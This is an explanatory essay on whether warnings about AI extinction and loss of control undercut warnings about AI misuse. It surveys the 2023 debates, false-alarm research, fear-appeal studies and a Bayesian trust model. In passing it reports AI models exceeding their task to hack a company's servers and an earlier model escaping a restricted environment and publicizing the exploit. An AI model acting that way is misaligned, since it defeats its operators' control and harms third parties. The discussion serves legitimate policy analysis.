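# Does Emphasizing Autonomous AI Risk Cost Credibility for Nearer Misuse Warnings?

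## The claim that extinction talk undermines warnings about misuse

Public warnings about artificial intelligence mostly concern two dangers: AI systems might escape the control of the people who run them, and people might use AI to hurt others. Many of the same scientists, executives and campaigners warn about both. Since 2023, critics have argued that warnings about loss of control, especially when they extend to human extinction, give audiences a reason to dismiss warnings about misuse, which concern harms that are nearer and easier to document. Others think the two kinds of warning do not compete, or that the first makes people more receptive to the second.

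The argument depends largely on credibility, meaning how far an audience believes a warning because of who gives it, apart from the evidence offered. Suppose a company reports a hacking campaign in detail, and an official dismisses the report because the company's chief executive has also predicted the end of humanity. The prediction has lowered the company's credibility with the official without weakening its evidence.

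### Two dangers that meet in cyberattacks

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons work or fraud. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic thought the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Some writers call this "autonomous AI risk." In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had gone beyond their task and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the incident and notes observers' caution that people had disabled some of the guardrails. The models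 clearly acted against their operators' intentions, but it is arguable whether the operators were unable to reliably stop or correct them.

Cyber offense is the hard case because an attack can look the same whether a person ordered it or an AI system began it on its own. A person can tell a system to break into a hospital's network, or a system pursuing some other goal can break in unasked because the network holds something useful to it. The hospital needs the same patches and monitoring in both cases, and it may be unable to tell which one it faces. Some cases also fall in between. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, worry about outsiders who gain unauthorized access to a powerful model and then, on purpose or by accident, set off behavior that nobody can contain.

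Misuse and autonomous AI risk differ in who intends the harm, and either can vary in scale. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides extinction scenarios into those caused by accidents and misuse, with biological and chemical weapons the main worry, and those caused by AI that pursues goals opposed to human interests. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) made much the same division for general readers. So an extinction warning, meaning a public statement that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, is usually about loss of control but can also be about accidents or misuse. Much confusion comes from comparing the largest version of one danger with an everyday version of the other.

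### How the dispute began

The dispute took its present shape in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It later passed 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", and in the same paragraph whether it should let machines spread propaganda and automate away jobs. Propaganda was the only deliberate misuse they mentioned.

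The letter cited a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Within days its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In May, after the AI pioneer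 Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of the technology, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise urged people to recognize science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the shortest and best-known extinction warning, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble explaining that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion.

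The sentence was brief and did not specify how extinction would happen. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use among the immediate risks. He also included AI-made bioweapons in a list of pathways to disaster, which *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported the next day. At least one later commentary, *AI and Cyber* from the British defense think tank RUSI, even describes the center as calling potential *misuse* a risk of extinction. Since some readers take the statement to be about loss of control and others take it to be about misuse, it is hard to blame it for undermining misuse warnings in favor of loss-of-control warnings.

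Swoboda and colleagues later set out the critics' objection in premises and called it the Distraction Argument. On this argument, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame public debate around future risks;
- it draws political leaders toward legislating for future AI.

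The next step in the argument is that extinction talk, if it has those effects, distracts from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues found the causal claims weak. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the arrival of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction.

None of the four effects involves anyone losing trust in a speaker. The Distraction Argument describes crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces attention to another whether or not anyone's credibility changes. The 2023 critics were also mostly concerned with harms like biased systems, lost privacy and exploited workers, and less with hackers. The claim about misuse warnings therefore needs its own evidence, because proving or refuting the Distraction Argument would not settle it.

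The 2023 reply that came closest to the credibility claim was Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day after the one-sentence statement. The three wrote that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centers at once if they really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. The leaders did not, which could lead an audience to doubt that they meant what they signed.

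### Three positions

Some argue that extinction talk damages credibility. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Brenner (2026) wrote in *AI Security Risks*, a piece for security professionals, that this kind of exaggeration gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning. Jones (2026) similarly complained in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that after years of alarms from the industry, the public no longer knows what to believe. But Brenner's example is a forecast about a cyberattack, not extinction. He objects to overstatement, and warnings about misuse can be overstated just as easily.

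Others hold that extinction talk does no harm, or helps. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people can discuss doomsday and present harms together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, went further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and that they grow suspicious when someone who fears that everyone will die asks only for annual reports.

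A third view is that misuse and autonomous AI risk have become one subject, so choosing between them is a mistake. Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited who could use it. Most people treated it as a misuse story, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili wanted policymakers to also ask what such a model does on its own when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. An earlier version had escaped a restricted environment and then publicized the exploit. They want loss of control, more than misuse, to guide the policy response. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, reaches a similar view from a security perspective. He argues that when a model breaks out of its test environment, trained investigators should handle it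 as an incident, with a timeline and evidence.

### Four questions inside the claim

"Extinction talk undermines misuse warnings" can mean at least four things, and a person could accept one while rejecting the rest.

1. Do people who hear extinction warnings come to believe misuse warnings less?
2. Do they care less about misuse, or rank it lower among their worries?
3. Do they trust the speaker less?
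4. Do governments do less about misuse?

Whether a loss of trust caused by extinction talk spreads to misuse warnings depends on how much the audience relies on that one speaker. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that in 2026 more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that AI-enabled cyberattacks could soon threaten hospitals and other organizations. Someone who no longer trusts Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, might still believe the letter because of the other signatories, or might distrust it because the two companies signed it.

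People who distrust AI companies often question their motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with future risks. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of fearmongering to win favorable regulation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is a decent argument that the suspicion is unfair, but an unfair suspicion can reduce trust in a speaker as much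 as a fair one.

Policy is the hardest of the four to interpret, as one failed bill shows. By Soares's summary, California's SB 1047 would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. National politicians were describing regulation as something that would protect incumbent firms and lose ground to China, and he took this as a sign that nobody had told them plainly about extinction. He conceded that the episode did not show which reading was right.

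All four questions also need a baseline. "Less" might mean less than if the same speaker had warned only about misuse, or less than if the speaker had said nothing about AI. Extinction talk could do worse than a warning about misuse alone and still leave people more alert than silence would. An experiment can test either comparison, but we can't make either from the historical record, because no country went through these years without hearing extinction warnings.

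### Who is listening

Most members of the public cannot check claims about AI agents and have to judge them by who is speaking, so they are the natural group in which to look for a credibility effect. Jones suspects that some already hear talk of existential risk as cover for everyday harms such as copyright theft, but he offers no measurements.

Journalists may respond in the opposite way, at least at first. Jones complains that reporters repeat round-number estimates of extinction risk and seldom ask for evidence. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees the same pattern in thirty years of American debate about cybersecurity, in which the news media treated serious people's worry as proof of a serious threat. If both are right, extreme warnings gain coverage, and any loss of credibility comes later, among readers. Lawson's history also suggests that some audiences were tired of catastrophic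 hacking scenarios well before anyone linked them to AI.

The evidence about legislators is largely anecdotal. Soares describes a dinner where other guests, urged to speak their minds to an elected official, only suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. They evidently thought this misuse warning was the respectable thing to say. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years. Soares admits that most elected officials declined to comment on his own book about extinction, though some praised it privately. The choice of speakers matters too. Lee points out that when Senator Bernie Sanders convened a briefing on AI dangers in September 2026, none of the three speakers had made a career in cybersecurity. Senators could have learned little about ordinary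 attacks even if they believed everything they heard.

Overstatement should damage credibility most with security officials, because they can check the claims. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that Amodei's scenario assumed the failure of three decades of defenses, from network monitoring to coordinated action against botnets. He called it "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, found other experts doubtful as well. Yet of the seven national security professionals whom Soares and his co-author approached about their book, five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. The sample is small and hand-picked, and praise for a book about extinction does not show how its readers would respond to a warning about hackers.

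Officials of this kind have their own reports of what criminals and foreign states do with AI, so they rely less than anyone on a chief executive's word. For them, crowding out may be a more serious worry than lost credibility. RUSI's commentary objects to exaggerated cyber threats from AI because they compete for attention and resources with problems such as Russian aggression and disinformation.

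## How one warning can weaken or strengthen belief in another

Suppose someone hears a warning about runaway AI and later hears one about hackers with AI tools. By then the listener might have dismissed the first speaker as a crank, be tired of bad news, or find the hackers easier to picture because of what the first speaker described. Psychologists and sociologists had theories about most of these reactions long before the debate over AI, and only some of those theories involve credibility.

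### Alarms that come to nothing

The false-alarm effect is the drop in response to a warning after earlier warnings seemed not to come true. The classic account is *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Breznitz. He told people in a laboratory that they would receive a strong electric shock at a set time, and let them watch the clock. He then called off the shock, threatened them again, and measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. In some versions, the warning came in three stages and people had about three minutes to protect themselves. Most who did so acted as soon as the first stage began.

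A canceled threat left people less afraid of the next one. Their fear dropped more when the canceled threat had seemed more probable, and when the new threat resembled the old one. Telling people why the shock was canceled did not restore their belief. Dow and Cutter, who studied hurricane evacuations, suggest instead that people who understand why a false alarm happened will respond just as well to the next alarm.

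By this account, a failed prediction should damage a speaker's credibility more if it was confident than if it was hedged. A forecast with a date, such as Amodei's six to twelve months for a takeover of the internet, can be publicly proven wrong. Most extinction warnings have no date. The one-sentence statement of 2023 gave none, so it has not yet been shown to be a false alarm. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, argues that a warning isn't a mistake just because the disaster never happens, any more than fire insurance is a mistake because the house never burns down. He also thinks speakers damage their credibility more by exaggerating how likely or how close a disaster is than by exaggerating how bad it would be.

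Similarity is harder to apply. A break-in by rogue AI agents looks a lot like a break-in by criminals using AI, but not much like extinction by an engineered virus. So if loss-of-control warnings fail, the ones about hacking are most likely to hurt the credibility of misuse warnings.

Fear of a shock due in three minutes is very different from unease about software, and Breznitz himself thought the phenomenon too complicated to study in its natural setting. Evidence from outside the laboratory is uneven. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) reports that a high rate of false alarms makes people less likely to act in advance, while *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) calls the findings mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites research in which failing to warn of tornadoes lowered trust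 in the National Weather Service, as false alarms did.

### Who gains from the warning

People also ask why someone is warning them. In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished between listeners' suspicion that a speaker's position prevents them from knowing the truth and the suspicion that the speaker knows it but won't report it. Speakers who argued against what their position led listeners to expect were more persuasive, because listeners could not dismiss the message as a product of that position.

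Warnings from AI companies are hard to classify on this scheme. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, but a listener who shares David Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic will hear the warning as lobbying. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation, reports a five-country survey in which 42% of people believed AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do.

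Suspicion of a speaker's motives is sometimes sensible. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied old health and environmental scares with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, includes the biases of an alarm's main sponsors among the things to examine when judging whether it is true. But suspicion can arise without a failed prediction, and it extends to everything the speaker says on the subject. Someone who thinks Anthropic talks up danger for money would discount its report on Chinese hackers even if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction. Critics who blame extinction talk for that disbelief would have to show that such talk increased the suspicion.

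### A limited supply of worry

Some theories don't depend on who gives the warning. One is the "finite pool of worry," the idea that when people worry more about one risk, they worry less about another. An article from the Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who in 1991 studied whether people prefer two bad events to happen close together or far apart. They proposed that people have a limited capacity to absorb losses, which gets used up and recovers with time. Writers who apply the idea to public opinion often leave out the recovery, which matters because a tired audience may only need time before it can worry about another risk.

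The psychologist Elke Weber brought the idea into the debate on climate change. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, recommended finding ways to make people feel the danger of global warming, but advised campaigners to do so carefully in case concern about other risks fell. According to Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she later attributed dips in concern about the climate to the attacks of September 2001 and the 2008 financial crisis. Both dips have other possible explanations, and Local News Matters' *Not at all, researchers find* describes later evidence that casts doubt on the hypothesis.

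In the AI dispute, a finite pool of worry would mean that concern about rogue AI crowds out concern about criminal uses of AI. But it isn't obvious which worries compete with each other. Weber's examples set climate change against terrorism and the economy, which are different subjects. Listeners who think of rogue AI and criminal AI as a single worry would have no reason to trade one against the other, though their worry about AI as a whole might displace worry about something else.

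### Messages too frightening to take in

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the best-known model of how people handle frightening messages. In her model, listeners first judge how severe the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. If it seems real, they get scared and consider whether there is a remedy that works and that they can carry out. If they think there is, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

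Misuse warnings usually come with something people can do. A hospital can patch its servers, and a pensioner can hang up on a caller impersonating a grandson. An extinction warning gives most listeners nothing comparable to do, except perhaps write to a legislator. Witte's model therefore explains why listeners might reject extinction warnings, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would also reject a warning about hackers. For that to happen, their excuse for dismissing the first warning must be general enough to cover the second, such as "these people exaggerate." An excuse such as "I don't want to think about dying" would not apply to the warning about hackers.

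The relationship may also hold for more ordinary dangers. *Underestimating terrorism threat*, by de Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, reviews psychological mechanisms by which official alerts can lead the public to underestimate the risk of an attack.

Trippenbach and his co-authors name three barriers of their own that keep people from engaging with extinction warnings:

- **Avoidance of mortality.** They rely on terror management theory, according to which people who are reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and reject the reminder.
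- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** People underestimate anything that compounds, even educated people who know about the bias. A scenario in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems therefore feels unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember and engage with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films like *The Terminator* help people to imagine one, but they also make it look like the business of superheroes.

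The authors consider an objection to the third barrier. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public even though nobody had lived through a full nuclear war either. They reply that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of them remembered the Second World War.

The barriers are not equally strong. The one about mortality rests on a theory whose best-known laboratory effect failed to appear in a large replication project, Many Labs 4, and it would apply equally to a warning that terrorists might use AI to make a plague. The ones about exponential growth and personal reference do separate the two subjects, since people can fear hackers without understanding compounding, and most have received a suspicious email. But all three are reasons why extinction warnings might fail to move people. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages side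 by side to see which would move people to act, the extinction theme came last. That could happen without the theme making the other messages less persuasive.

### Radicals who make room, and dangers that come to mind

The radical flank effect occurs when a group's more extreme demands raise or lower support for its moderate allies. The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea in the 1980s from the history of the American civil rights movement. Support can rise because the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or because officials and donors would rather deal with them than with the radicals. It can fall because the public cannot tell the two apart, or because opponents deliberately blur the difference. Both effects have occurred in other movements.

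For AI, the radicals might be MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and the moderates might be a security agency asking for better defenses at hospitals. Next to a ban, paying for patches looks modest. But this contrast affects how acceptable a demand seems, so it could raise support for the hospital plan without convincing anyone that hackers are dangerous. It also needs at least two parties. When a chief executive warns of extinction and then of hackers, there is no separate moderate to benefit from the comparison, and the audience has to decide whether to believe the same speaker on both.

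The other way one warning can strengthen another doesn't depend on allies. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued more broadly that people respond to danger partly through emotion, not by calculation alone. Weber describes how such feelings spread because the mind links things that are similar or that occurred together. Someone who gets food poisoning, for example, avoids both the dish and others that taste like it. A vivid account of AI agents breaking into a power company might similarly make people more uneasy about criminals who use AI to break into one. It would do little to strengthen a warning about forged invoices, and an account of extinction by tiny machines would do little to strengthen the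 warning about break-ins or the one about invoices.

Experience affects belief in these warnings more than description does. Weber and two colleagues offered people a choice between a certain $9 and a gamble that paid $10 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. When people read the odds, 72% took the certain $9. When they had to learn the odds by drawing cards, only 24% did, partly because people give more weight to recent draws, and a rare outcome seldom appears among them. When it has just appeared, they give it too much weight. A real AI break-in should therefore strengthen belief in both warnings more than speeches would, at least for a while.

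### Trust as arithmetic

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief according to how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. It can show how one warning might weaken belief in another even if nobody panics, grows tired of warnings or holds a grudge.

Suppose an audience thinks a speaker is 70% likely to be candid and 30% likely to be an alarmist. Both kinds of speaker warn of a real danger 90% of the time. When the danger isn't real, a candid speaker warns 10% of the time and an alarmist still warns 90% of the time. An alarmist's warning is therefore no evidence that the danger is real.

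The speaker now warns of a cyber threat that the audience had thought 30% likely to be real. If the threat is real, the chance of the speaker warning of it is 0.9. If it is not real, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The audience's belief in the threat therefore rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.34), or about 53%.

Suppose instead that the speaker had first issued an extinction warning, which the audience thought only 5% likely to be true. A candid speaker would have issued it with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, and an alarmist with probability 0.9. The audience's trust in the speaker's candor falls from 70% to (0.7 × 0.14) / (0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 27%. The probability that the speaker would warn of an unreal cyber threat rises from 0.34 to about 0.69, so the same warning about hackers raises the audience's belief in the threat from 30% to only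 about 36%.

The extinction warning has not failed entirely, since belief in extinction itself rises from 5% to about 12%. The loss shows up in the next subject. Other histories give other results:

| What came before the cyber warning | Trust in candor | Belief in the cyber threat afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 53% |
| Extinction warning, thought 5% likely | 27% | 36% |
| The same, then an event that proves it right | 70% | 53% |
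| The same, then proof that it was wrong | 21% | 34% |
| Warning about another misuse, thought 30% likely | 47% | 42% |
| Extinction warning, then noticeable silence about another danger thought 5% likely | 76% | 57% |

An event that proves the extinction warning right returns trust only to 70%, because an alarmist would have issued the same warning. Proof that the warning was wrong lowers belief in the cyber threat by only two more points, because the audience was already nearly sure it was wrong and had lowered its trust when the warning was issued. Breznitz's subjects, by contrast, lost their fear only after a threat had failed to materialize.

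The warning about another misuse is a fairer comparison than silence. It also lowers trust, as every warning does in this example unless the audience is already certain of the danger. The extinction warning lowers belief in the cyber threat by 17 points, but any first warning the audience thought 30% likely would have lowered it by 11. The drop depends on how implausible the audience finds the first warning, and audiences differ. Among people who already think extinction is 50% likely, trust falls only to 56% and belief in the cyber threat ends at 46%. The drop is also smaller when the audience distrusts the speaker from the start. At 30% initial trust, belief in the cyber threat falls from 37% to 31%.

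When an audience sees a speaker pass up a single chance to warn, this more than restores the credibility lost through earlier warnings, because an alarmist would almost never do so. A company could achieve this by publishing a test that found its model unable to help with some kind of weapon, and publicizing that result as widely as its warnings.

Evidence that the audience can check for itself narrows the gap even more. Suppose analysts publish traces of an attack, and those traces are 20 times as likely to appear if the cyber threat is real as if it isn't. Belief in the threat then rises to 96% when the speaker has no history and 92% when the speaker has warned of extinction, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to four. Security officials with their own logs are in a similar position.

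The result also depends on which kind of insincerity the audience fears, and much of the dispute over AI companies is about this. An insincere speaker who would lose money by warning might keep quiet nine times out of ten, whether or not the danger is real. If the audience fears that kind of insincerity, the extinction warning raises trust from 70% to 77%.

The example treats the two dangers as unrelated, which works against the view that one warning helps the other. If the audience instead sees them as so closely related that a real extinction danger would make the cyber threat certain, belief in the cyber threat after both warnings is 40%, up from 36% but well short of 53%. To help on balance, the extinction warning would have to work more on people's feelings or imagination, as Weber describes, than on their logic.

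Whether the audience's belief is 36% instead of 53% matters depends on the cost of acting. Roulston and Smith (2004) made this argument about "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", saying the villagers should have tolerated many false alarms if the sheep were valuable enough. If protecting a network costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, its owner should pay at 53%, at 36%, and even at the audience's initial 30%. If protection costs two fifths of the damage, the owner should pay at 53% but not at 36%, so the lost trust changes the decision.

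The numbers are invented, and the two types are crude. "Alarmist" includes honest people who overestimate every danger. The example also leaves out competence. Both types miss a real danger 10% of the time, so a miss doesn't lower trust in the speaker, whereas the forecasters who missed tornadoes did lose trust.

### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can affect the same listener in opposite directions, so if a survey shows no change in concern about misuse, there may be no effect, or opposing effects may cancel out. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers would have to vary the speaker, let time pass, and measure trust, belief and worry separately.

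| Mechanism | What researchers should see if it is at work |
|---|---|
| False-alarm effect | Response to misuse warnings holds up until a predicted event fails to arrive, then drops, most of all after confident forecasts of similar dangers. |
| Suspicion of motives | The same words lose force when a company speaks and keep it when someone with nothing to gain does. |
| Revised trust in candor | Belief drops at once, more among people who find the first warning implausible, and hardly at all where they can check the evidence. |
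| Finite pool of worry | Worry about misuse falls whoever speaks, while belief and trust stay put. It recovers with time, and a shock outside AI has the same effect. |
| Defensive avoidance | People turn away when the warning offers them nothing useful to do, and stop doing so when it does. |
| The three Seismic barriers | Extinction warnings move people little, and misuse warnings work as well after them as before. |
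| Radical flank effect | Support for moderate measures shifts, up or down, without any change in belief about the danger, and only when different groups make the demands. |
| Ease of imagining | Concern about both dangers rises, more when the two stories resemble each other, even if nobody knows who told the first one. |

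## What false alarms and past risk campaigns show

Weather forecasters issue thousands of warnings, most of them false alarms, and anyone can check afterwards whether the storm arrived. Researchers therefore know far more about failed tornado warnings than about failed warnings from AI experts. They have also run many experiments on how people respond to frightening messages, and a few on how people respond to radical campaigners.

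### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, in which no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This false-alarm ratio varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared it with casualty records from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after controlling for tornado strength and other influences. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

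The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning either more or less readily.

Casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings, so Trainor and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of a real warning. Their estimates imply that where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. They thought this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and urged readers to treat it with caution.

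One reason for caution is that residents had little idea how often their warnings were false alarms. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from one to ten, nearly 65% answered one or two, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than people who thought they were rare. If false alarms discouraged action by destroying belief in the forecasters, people who noticed more of them should have responded less. Residents may learn from experience without being able to report what they have learned, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way.

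Lim and colleagues found no effect of the actual false alarm ratio on what people did. They surveyed about 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to each county's tornado warning record over the previous five years. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of their warnings were false; the true figure was about 87%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have taken protective action. When a tornado failed to appear, people reported feeling much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. The surveys weren't a very sensitive test, however, because every local warning in those five years had been false for about 30% of respondents, which left little variation to analyze.

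Japanese residents behaved more as the fable would predict. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed people in Kyushu, a rainy region with frequent flood warnings. People who thought many of the warnings were false were less likely to evacuate, though the link was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when no flood came. As in the American surveys, the actual share of false warnings did not predict the share people perceived. The researchers suggest that distrust of the authorities may make people see more false alarms. If so, lost credibility would help create a reputation for crying wolf as well as result from it.

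### Salt on the roads

Unlike field studies, laboratory experiments can assign people to unreliable forecasters. In an experiment described in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of play money on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, which it did on 18 nights. At those prices, salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A computer aid advised most of the students, and LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salting.

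| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Even with the best advice, almost two-thirds of warnings were false alarms. Reducing that share to about half meant missing most of the freezes.

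LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, reported that students made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. Telling them the chance of freezing along with the advice improved their compliance and their decisions. However, the four false-alarm rates tested were close together, so the results don't show how people would treat a source that is almost always wrong.

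In an earlier experiment with the same task, the aid's advice to salt was good on average but produced false alarms nearly 60% of the time, and participants followed it for an average of three nights before abandoning it. In another version, participants who first received a run of poor forecasts did not recover their trust when the forecasts improved. LeClerc found that giving probabilities protected trust against errors, which supports the idea that hedged forecasts damage a speaker's credibility less than confident ones.

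False alarms and missed events both change behavior. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people bought protection against extreme seasons. People who often got false alarms bought less protection than people with accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer trusted forecasts of safety.

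In all these studies, the false alarm and the later warning concern the same hazard. They bear on whether failed extinction forecasts would weaken later ones, but the dispute over AI is about whether they would also weaken warnings about hackers. The closest parallel in weather research is a concern raised by Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany. She told Nautilus that people who receive too many missing-person alerts on their phones may switch the alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. This could happen even if their opinion of tornado forecasters stayed the same.

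### Frightening messages rarely backfire

Critics of extinction talk often assume that people reject a message that frightens them too much. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested that assumption in a meta-analysis that pooled results from 248 independent samples in 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in all. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

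On average the frightening message worked. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which such messages reliably backfired, but the effect varied:

| Kind of message | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Told people that they could act, or that acting would work | 0.43 |
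| Did not | 0.21 |
| Recommended doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommended doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stressed both severity and personal risk | 0.39 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 |
| Stressed neither | 0.12 (not clearly different from zero) |

An extinction warning usually stresses severity and gives the listener little to do, so it resembles the weaker kinds of message. Still, these results contradict a strong version of Witte's model, in which a threat without a remedy drives people into denial. They also count against Trippenbach's barrier about mortality, because the 89 studies whose messages mentioned death showed no worse results overall than the rest. The lowest average effect, −0.11, came from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to do something that might hurt their self-esteem, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.41 to 0.18, which includes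 zero.

Messages that portrayed a lot of fear worked about as well as those that portrayed a moderate amount. If this held for AI, the added fear in a warning of extinction would make it neither more nor less effective than a warning of a serious disaster.

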